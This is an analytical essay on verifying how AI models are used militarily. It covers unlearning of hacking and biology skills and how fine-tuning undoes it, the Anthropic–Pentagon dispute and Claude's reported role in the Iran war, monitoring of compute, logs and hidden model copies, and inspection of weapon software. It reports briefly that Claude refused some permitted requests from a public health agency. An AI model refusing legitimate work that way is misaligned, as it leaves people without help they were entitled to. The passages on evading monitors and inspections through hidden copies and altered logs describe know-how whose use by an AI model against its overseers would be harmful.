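The US Air Force converted 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, mainly by removing a few electrical parts. Developers can try something similar with an AI model by keeping certain material out of its training data or by training it to lose a skill it already has.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and from the practice tasks on which the model learns by trial and error, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company wanted to keep the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for the older Kimi K3.

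The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Someone who understands how a program works can also find ways to break it. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. A score of 81 per cent meets that aim, since by Moonshot's own count a rival open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7 per cent. The result shows that developers can weaken a skill while keeping related ones, but it does not fairly test whether they could remove the skill entirely if they accepted a model that was worse at programming.

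The link between wanted and unwanted skills also complicates the definition of "unlearning". *Position* (2026) argues that, for language models, the word should mean only a result equivalent to retraining the model without the material in question. If that material also helped the model with useful work, unlearning it has to make the model worse at that work. A method that keeps the useful skill may still be valuable, but the paper calls it suppression or editing. Under this definition, making the satellite model unlearn every image of a vehicle might also make it worse at spotting tractors, which the agriculture ministry may need it to do.

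How long a removal lasts depends heavily on when the developer does it. O'Brien and colleagues report that when a finished model is trained to lose knowledge, a few dozen to a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning usually undo the removal. They tried leaving the knowledge out from the beginning by filtering the training text for suspicious terms. In one version, a second program checked the documents the filter found. Models trained on the remaining text had little knowledge of the chosen biology topics and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They still had little knowledge of those topics after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on them, which made the removal more than ten times as resistant as the best methods that work on a finished model.

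This protection has a serious gap, because the researchers also found that the filtered models made good use of a document containing the answer when given one. In the satellite example, a model trained without images of a certain missile launcher might still find one if the operator supplied a reference photograph. Another method could block the use of supplied documents, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

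A newer method combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work even better in still larger models. But undoing it in the largest model still took only about 2 million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original training.

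These figures seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens. This is probably partly because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, and a model can improve quickly at this by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Both teams also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights, so neither result shows how well removal would hold up in a leading model.

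*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method closer to removing a part from an aircraft. The developer trains a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a chosen set of its weights, which can then be removed. In a test on biology articles from Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between losing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering did. It was also less affected by mislabelled articles, because the model stored much of what it learned from them in the chosen weights anyway.

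An inspector could check a claim that a skill had been removed from a model better than Russia's inspectors could check the B-52s. The inspector could fine-tune a copy of the model on the forbidden subject and see how quickly the skill returned. If it came back within a few dozen steps, the developer had probably only hidden it. Russian inspectors had no comparable way to try reconnecting a bomber's nuclear equipment. A low test score alone would not be enough to confirm removal, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

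### The copies an inspector does not see

Even a perfect test of this kind would apply only to the copy of the model that the inspector examines, and a developer can weaken one copy while keeping another that has the full skill. Moonshot, for instance, trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to measure their effect. The Air Force could not duplicate a B-52 before converting it, so each conversion left it with one fewer nuclear-capable bomber.

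Copying even a very large model is easy. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive that costs less than many phones. Sending them to another country over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over three hours. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

An inspector can at least check whether two files are the same. A standard calculation turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single weight would almost certainly change the code. By comparing codes, an inspector could confirm that the model on a ministry's server was the one that had passed the tests. But the check works only on servers the inspector can reach. A government could show a crop model with no military training in every data centre it had declared, and keep the army's version on a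 drive in a safe. Loading that version back onto a server would take minutes or hours.

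## Who can know how an AI model is used

Ordinary use leaves no trace in an AI model's weights, so evidence of use has to come from the requests people send, the answers they get and any records of these. Whoever operates the computers that run the model largely controls who else can see that evidence.

### One request in three arrangements

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's records program for a summary of a patient's last three visits. The program, which a contractor wrote, adds its standing instructions and the notes from the visits, encrypts everything and sends it to a data centre. A server there decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back an answer. The developer may check the exchange along the way. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court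 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In this public service, the nurse sees the question and the answer but usually not the contractor's instructions. The contractor can record the whole exchange and often what the nurse does next. The cloud operator knows which account is paying and how much computing that account uses. The text also passes through the operator's machines, but its contracts normally forbid it to read the text. A developer that runs the service itself can read the text unless it has promised not to. A developer that does read it may still misjudge the purpose, since a request to list every building in a report could come from an insurer or a military targeting staff.

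An officer's request on a classified network goes through the same steps, but on machines that the developer cannot access. The California court case describes in unusual detail this arrangement for Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Anthropic delivers the model to the US Defense Department or one of its main contractors, and the department and outside cloud companies test it. After that, Anthropic cannot see the requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

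An Anthropic executive gave this description, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems. But the government offered no evidence against the description, and eventually told the court that real-time access was not its true concern.

An army that downloads a model's open weights can run the model on its own servers. The developer may learn that someone downloaded the weights, but it can't see the requests, because they never leave the army's network.

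| Who | Public service | Classified network | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Own requests and answers | Own requests and answers | Own requests and answers |
| Contractor whose software wraps the model | The whole exchange | Depends on its contract and its staff's clearances | Depends on its contract, if there is a contractor |
| Cloud operator | Account, timing and computing load | Similar data, for cleared staff | Nothing, unless the army rents its machines |
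| Developer | The text, unless it has agreed not to look | Nothing, in the case of Claude Gov | Downloads at most |
| Foreign government | Encrypted traffic at best | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row assumes that the foreign government has no spies in the right place and no legal power over the companies. That government would be the other party to any arms agreement, and it can learn the least about how the model is used in all three arrangements.

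### Claude in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Both sides in the California case accepted that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* identifies two of those companies as Amazon Web Services and Palantir, an American data analysis company.

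Claude's part in the war itself is known only from press reports. Newsweek reported that Palantir's Maven system, which helps military staff find and select targets, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. On 27 February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the order gave the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Using Claude in Iran the next day therefore did not breach the order, although Outlook Business presents it as defiance.

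Press reports citing American officials blamed the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be correct, because good software can still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building. But Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement does not address whether the staff used Maven to choose the target.

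It is unknown whether anyone asked Claude about the site and, if so, what information it received, what it answered, and whether the answer influenced the person who approved the strike.

Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei as saying that the strike did not cross Anthropic's limits whether or not Claude was involved, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, Amodei was presumably relying on what others had said or on how the military normally works. Even if his statement is true, Claude could have had a large role, because a model that ranks 50 possible targets affects which ones an officer looks at, even if the officer approves every strike.

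Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to about one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared the work, and planners probably chose a lot of the targets beforehand, so the average does not show that anyone rushed. To find out how carefully a person considered the Minab strike, an investigator would need to know when someone opened the file and when someone approved it.

### The dispute over two forbidden uses

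When the war began, Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) were already in open conflict over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

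In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

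Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or might use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do. The next day Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department issued the formal designations in early March.

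Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington DC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A procurement law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems | A 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
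| On the definition | It covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms | It covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| On free speech | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The different definitions explain part of the split. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account that quotes the opinion at length. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin gave weight to an email that Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to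 a deal, even though the department had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

The label under the 2018 law remains in force and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

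The two sides were fighting over a rule that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Lin's order calls the terms for military work "a purely contractual limit". Like Pakistan's assurances about its F-16s, the terms depended on the recipient keeping its word. Anthropic knew even less about how its model was used than the United States knew about the jets, because American intelligence could at least watch Pakistan.

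### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The limits on weapons rely largely on existing law and department policy. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances.

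Google reportedly accepted similar language in a contract for classified work. The Information reported in April 2026 that the contract allowed use of Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations.

All three companies named much the same two dangers. Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if they were legal, while the other two companies' terms mostly leave the limits to the law and the government's interpretation of it. If a new legal opinion had allowed the military to buy and analyse Americans' location data on a large scale, Anthropic could still have objected under its contract, but a company that had accepted all lawful uses would have had a weaker case.

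OpenAI's arrangement seems to offer better visibility than Anthropic's, because a company that runs its own safety systems in the cloud, with cleared staff, could notice things that Anthropic could not. In an internal memo published by The Information and quoted in Lin's order, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was a competitor writing on the day Anthropic lost the customer. The value of the arrangement depends on what the cleared employees can read and whom they can tell, and OpenAI has not published enough to settle that. An employee who saw a forbidden use on a classified system could not legally describe it to the public, or even to most colleagues.

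### Open weights in military hands

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how people use the copies they download. Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the researchers had added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and that their published papers had revealed the project. Meta had no monitoring that could have detected the project and no practical way to stop it. The same month, Meta changed its policy to let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, and Scale AI released Defense Llama. The new policy did not affect what the Chinese researchers could do with the copy they already had.

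Chinese armed forces have since turned to Chinese models. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, an October 2025 Reuters investigation, found a dozen military procurement notices from that year that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The state arms maker Norinco also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

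Procurement notices are good evidence of what an army wants to buy, but weaker evidence of what its units use. A manufacturer's presentation is weaker still, because it is also advertising. All of this evidence came from papers, tenders and sales material that the users' side chose to publish. If China's armed forces stopped publishing such documents, outsiders would lose most of their information about military use of DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's download records would not replace it.

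### What terms, logs and audits can prove

Terms of use show what a customer promised. They give the supplier grounds to complain or end the contract, but only if it learns of a breach. Asking questions was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out whether customers were respecting its terms. Bot Mutiny writes that, according to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The government presented a question from an Anthropic executive about a military operation as evidence that the company might interfere. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

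Logs are stronger evidence. A complete log would record each request, the time, the user's account, the model version and the answer. For Minab, it could show whether anyone asked Claude about the site and what it replied. An investigator would also need Maven's records to see who read the answer and for how long. No log could show whether the officer would have approved the strike without the model.

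Auditing one of Anthropic's two limits would be very different from auditing the other. Mass surveillance takes many requests, so it should show up in a sample. Suppose a system handles a million requests a month, 100 of them forbidden, and an auditor reads 10,000 at random. The auditor has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one forbidden request. If 5,000 are forbidden, which is more like mass surveillance, the auditor is practically certain to find some. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as surveillance, and whether the people concerned were Americans.

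Whether an attack was autonomous depends mainly on whether a person approved it after the model produced its answer. If that approval is recorded at all, it is in the logs of the weapon or the targeting system. The model's log could look the same whether an officer studied the answer for ten minutes or a program sent the coordinates straight to a drone.

The operator might also alter the log. A common protection is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then makes all the later codes wrong. The operator could recalculate them, so an outsider should receive the latest code every day. If a dispute arose a year later, the outsider could use the saved codes to check that the old entries had not been changed. Because the codes reveal nothing useful about the requests, a government could give them to a court or even to a rival.

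The method protects only what the operator logged, so an army could still send forbidden requests to a hidden copy of the model. Cryptographic proof of what a machine computed could help with machines an auditor knows about, but not with undeclared ones.

An investigator from the same government can therefore establish quite a lot from logs, given a clearance and the power to compel people to hand over other records. A supplier can establish less, because it normally gets no access. A foreign government can establish very little, because the state using the model would have to reveal its targets and intelligence sources to share the logs, and redacting those details would remove much of the evidence. A neutral third party might read the logs and report only a verdict, but both states would have to trust it with secrets they seldom share even with allies.

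### The case against supervision by the supplier

The Pentagon's basic objection was about authority. Michael said Anthropic had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Even if such calls were rare, a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on the company answering and agreeing. Company executives are also not accountable to voters for the outcome. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. A company may criticise the government and refuse its business, Thayer writes, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on it.

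The government also feared that the limits would grow. Its lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A developer can build its preferences into a model through training and safeguards, which can stop a user in a way that a contract cannot. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The episode was harmless, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

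This argument about training became the centre of the government's case. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but dropped that claim when the evidence showed that the company had no access. It then argued that Anthropic could alter a future version before delivering it. The appeals court accepted this, reasoning that the department could not keep using old models "trapped in amber" and would have to take new ones that Anthropic had trained.

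The department thus had a verification problem of its own. It could test each new model, but no test covers every situation, and at the hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin answered that the same is true of every supplier's models, so it was no reason to single out Anthropic. That is a convincing objection to the label, but the problem remains. If the department worries about hidden refusals in Claude, it has some reason to worry about them in models from OpenAI and Google too.

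The government's case is strong against a supplier that can stop an operation under way. It is much weaker against contract limits that the supplier cannot enforce, especially as the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is weaker still against keeping records for someone other than the supplier to examine afterwards. An inspector general or a congressional committee could read the logs of a strike without having the power to block the next one, and would have a better claim than a company to judge whether the strike was lawful.

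Even these overseers depend on the department's cooperation. By the summer of 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation of the Minab strike. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee responded by approving a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the investigation.

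## Checking chips, data centres and weapon systems instead

Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that past treaties relied on physical measurements like this one, which trained experts could check against an agreed standard. AI models give off no comparable physical signal for inspectors to measure.

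Inspectors who cannot tell a model's purpose from its weights could instead examine the chips and data centres that run it. If the model helps to control a weapon, they could examine the weapon.

### Counting chips

Computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor. People can copy and hide data and algorithms, but the chips that train a leading model fill buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a country has only so many chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for secret work.

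Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them. If a leading model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, the 50,000 unaccounted-for chips would need at least 200 days. The country could still train the model with them, but the other side would have more time to notice. Training could take less time if the country also had a secret chip factory or a large stock of gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

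Limits on computing power also go out of date. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed limit and, after three years, match a model that had once needed 16 times that much compute.

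A targeting staff only needs to use a trained model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights of Kimi K3, so the 50,000 missing chips in the example could run more than 2,700 copies. Counting chips is therefore a reasonable way to find out who could train a leading model, but a poor way to find out who is using one.

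Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, has sketched an agreement that would use such counts. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and undeclared runs above that size would be violations. AI companies and data centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories. The agreement would give warning without limiting what either country could build. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, because a government that expected this would want to keep its lead secret. The warning would also have to come before a developer had finished training a model and copied it, because discovering the run after that would no longer prevent anything.

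### Proving what a chip did without revealing it

A joint body that could read everything in a rival's data centres would learn far more than the treaty required. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that avoid this. They made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold in difficult conditions: that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail.

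Their central proposal would let a data centre's owner prove that its computing followed an agreed rule while keeping the data secret:

1. As the data centre works, trusted hardware calculates short codes from the data and programs involved. The other government receives only the codes.
2. Later, the owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built, inspected and guarded.
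3. Machines there recalculate the codes. A match shows that the owner has supplied the data that the chips actually used.
4. The machines test the data against the treaty's rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The trusted hardware could be built into the AI chips. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them process private data and prove which program they ran. Adding new features of this kind would take years, and a government could not inspect a finished chip's full structure without destroying it. The alternative is to put separate devices on the network connections between machines. These could be simple enough for older factories to make, perhaps with both governments taking part. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install them in as little as several months.

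The same method could check how a developer trained a model. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from different points in the run. The neutral machines would then repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Suppose a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 50 of them. Repeating 60 segments chosen at random would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, using 6 per cent of the computation of the original training. The comparison would have to allow for small differences, because today's chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation.

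Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

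The report estimates that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These are rough estimates for a system that nobody has built. The report also says it is not yet clear whether a neutral data centre could be secure enough for two rivals to trust it with military secrets. The "yes" for data centres in the table is therefore better read as "probably, if the engineering works".

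### What monitoring compute can and cannot verify

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size: no training run exceeded the limit | Chip counts, electricity use, training records | Secret chips, or one run split between several sites |
| Place: the chips are where their owner says they are | Visits and satellite images | Armed forces want to hide the locations of important chips |
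| Type of work: the chips were training a model, or only running one | Records from trusted hardware | Ordinary usage data is a poor guide |
| Rules: the work followed an agreed rule | The neutral data centre's tests | The rule has to be one that a computer can test |
| Purpose: the work was civilian | None of the above | The same computation can serve both uses |

Harack and colleagues report that it is very difficult to classify reliably what type of work chips are doing, even with good access to data on how hard the chips are working and even when nobody is hiding anything. Trusted hardware could do much better because it would record what the chips processed.

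Such a system could in principle check every request that passed through a data centre, but it could not show whether the work was military. A computer can only test a rule that someone has expressed in terms of the data. A rule against requests that mention missile launchers would be easy to test, but users could avoid it by choosing other words. A rule against helping to choose targets would depend on what people do with the answers, which happens outside the data centre.

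Many of the rules that Harack and colleagues consider, such as a limit on the size of models, would apply to both civilian and military users. Like a treaty's counting rule, a size limit applies whatever the owner intends, which places some burden on civilian users.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a narrower proposal, under which countries would monitor only the compute they use to develop military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. This would spare civilian companies from monitoring, but inspectors would have to know in advance which computing was military. The proposal could work for data centres that an army had declared as its own, though it would not detect an army that rented time in a commercial data centre.

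### Tracing the command to fire

When a model controls a weapon, inspectors can check whether the model is able to fire it by examining the wiring and software inside that particular machine. They do not need to know what else the model is for.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed letting inspectors examine only the relevant parts of a weapon's software, which it calls "verification zones". Experts had often assumed that inspectors would need to read all of the software, since any unread part might hide a program that could fire the weapon, but few armed forces would allow that.

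Suppose a treaty requires a human decision before a drone uses force. The drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and weapon release. The weapon-release subsystem would be a verification zone, where inspectors could examine the hardware and code. The fuel system and the drone's main operating system could remain closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contained AI. Inspectors would then trace every path by which a command could reach the weapon-release subsystem. The drone would pass if those commands could come only from an open zone under human control.

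Designers could make the tracing easier by sending all commands through a checkpoint, a short program that inspectors could read in full. A checkpoint might let an AI navigation system pass on a target's coordinates but block any firing command it sends. Designers could also leave out the physical connection between two subsystems.

Mittelsteadt also suggested looking for specialised AI chips. This is simpler and reveals less about the design, but it is less reliable. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be fast enough for a small drone.

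A drone's software could be changed soon after it passed an inspection. Inspectors could compare file codes at each visit, as they could for a model's weights, or fit a device that regularly recalculated and transmitted the file codes. Mittelsteadt's more speculative suggestion is a sensor that would detect changes in the faint radiation the electronics emit as they run a program. But an army could object to any transmitter on a combat drone, since an enemy might use the signal to find the drone.

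The proposal has other practical problems. Many weapons have closely connected subsystems, so designers would have to build verification zones into new models. Opening part of the code could also help hackers. An army might follow the rule inside the drone but connect an AI program to the human operator's controls on the ground. Harack and colleagues point out that the rule would still restrict such an army, because the drone would need a link to the ground, which an enemy could jam.

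They doubt that states would accept such inspections, because almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy work out how to defeat it. Verification zones reduce that risk but don't remove it. The idea is probably most useful for large, expensive weapons that a country owns in small numbers, since inspectors would need a way to check every one.

### Limiting what outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that are visible and hard to change, such as size, weight, range and payload, rather than software. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. An inspector would not have to tell an intelligent drone from a simple one, and a software update could not turn a legal drone into an illegal one.

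The INF Treaty used the same approach when it banned missiles of certain ranges regardless of warhead. A ban on small armed drones would demand a greater sacrifice, because to get rid of the autonomous ones, armies would also have to give up the cheap, remotely controlled drones that have become a standard weapon in Ukraine. It would also be hard to verify, because a soldier can attach a grenade to a civilian drone in a workshop. The approach suits larger weapons better, such as uncrewed ships or long-range aircraft.

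Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules about behaviour. Countries could agree on how an armed autonomous ship should act near other ships, including how it should signal before using force. Other crews could see whether the ship obeyed, and the designers could use any software they liked. But a navy could change the ship's behaviour with an update just before a war.

Governments have successfully regulated a weapon by its intended purpose at least once. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, without limiting how powerful a laser can be. The ban has held so far. But Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the history of arms control that limits succeed most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. Armies could achieve most of what blinding lasers offered in other ways, whereas many armed forces expect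 AI to transform war.

### Planning, intelligence and cyber operations

Much military AI does not control a weapon directly. A model that summarises intercepted messages, compares plans for an invasion or writes code to break into a network can run on the same servers as one that answers customers' complaints. Inspectors then have no weapon, such as a drone, to examine, and there is no visible feature for an agreement to limit.

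A country that suffers a cyberattack may find traces of it but often cannot tell who was responsible, and armed forces can prepare such attacks in secret. Intelligence work and planning may leave no effects that outsiders can connect to AI. The same is true of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which Lamberth and Scharre say an adversary would probably be unable to observe. The United States committed to human control over nuclear weapons in its 2022 nuclear policy, but other governments have no obvious way to check whether it is keeping that commitment.

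Delayed inspection is one option. An army could hand over the codes for its records immediately and let a neutral data centre test the records a year or more later, when the plans in them were no longer sensitive. This might deter some violations, because officers would expect the evidence to come out eventually. However, the army would have to trust the data centre with its methods as well as its old plans.

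Vaynman and Volpe, whose theory places AI in the "dead zone" of arms control, propose making military and civilian AI systems, which currently look alike, distinguishable. Their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would mark their military AI systems with special hardware or watermarks, for example, that others could verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to important markets.

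The proposal resembles the B-52 fairings under SALT II, which were credible because Soviet satellites might have detected an unmarked bomber carrying cruise missiles. An army that ran an unmarked copy of a model for military planning would be much less likely to be caught. The marks could help honest governments show which systems they regard as military, but they would be poor evidence that no unmarked military systems existed.

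### Better monitoring can expose more secrets

Daley argues that improved monitoring technology could make agreement harder, because a tool that is better at detecting violations is also better at spying.

In Daley's example of declared training runs, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. The answers would help confirm the size of a run, but they would also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of brief reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store everything for a better AI system to analyse in ten years.

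Daley describes a feedback loop that could follow. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would require more intrusive access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better spy satellites are a partial counterexample, because they made agreements easier even though they revealed many Soviet secrets besides missile silos. But the satellites were collecting those secrets whether or not there was a treaty, so Moscow gave away little more by accepting their use for verification. It is much harder to learn what happens inside a data centre without the owner's help. Daley's concern is therefore more persuasive for AI than it would have been for missiles, although the loop is still a prediction that no negotiation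 has tested.

Daley proposes several ways to slow the loop. The main one is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected country check what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

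Specialists from both sides could also test the equipment together before negotiations begin, so that a politician could not block a treaty just by suggesting a new way to cheat. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on methods that later became part of the system for verifying a nuclear test ban. AI verification would need much shorter development cycles, because equipment designed for today's data centres might be useless in 20 years.

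Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is meant to achieve the same separation, since only the test results would leave it. They also suggest putting chips in sealed, monitored containers that armed forces could move to secret locations. Inspectors could then verify what the chips were doing without knowing the chips' location. But results can also reveal information, especially when there are thousands of them, so Daley is probably right that some leakage is unavoidable.

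### Who would do the inspecting

States can inspect each other or leave the work to an international organisation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied this choice in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

They found that treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. Two governments can arrange mutual visits, but 100 members would have to organise visits between 4,950 pairs of countries, and a country could dismiss a rival's findings as politically motivated.

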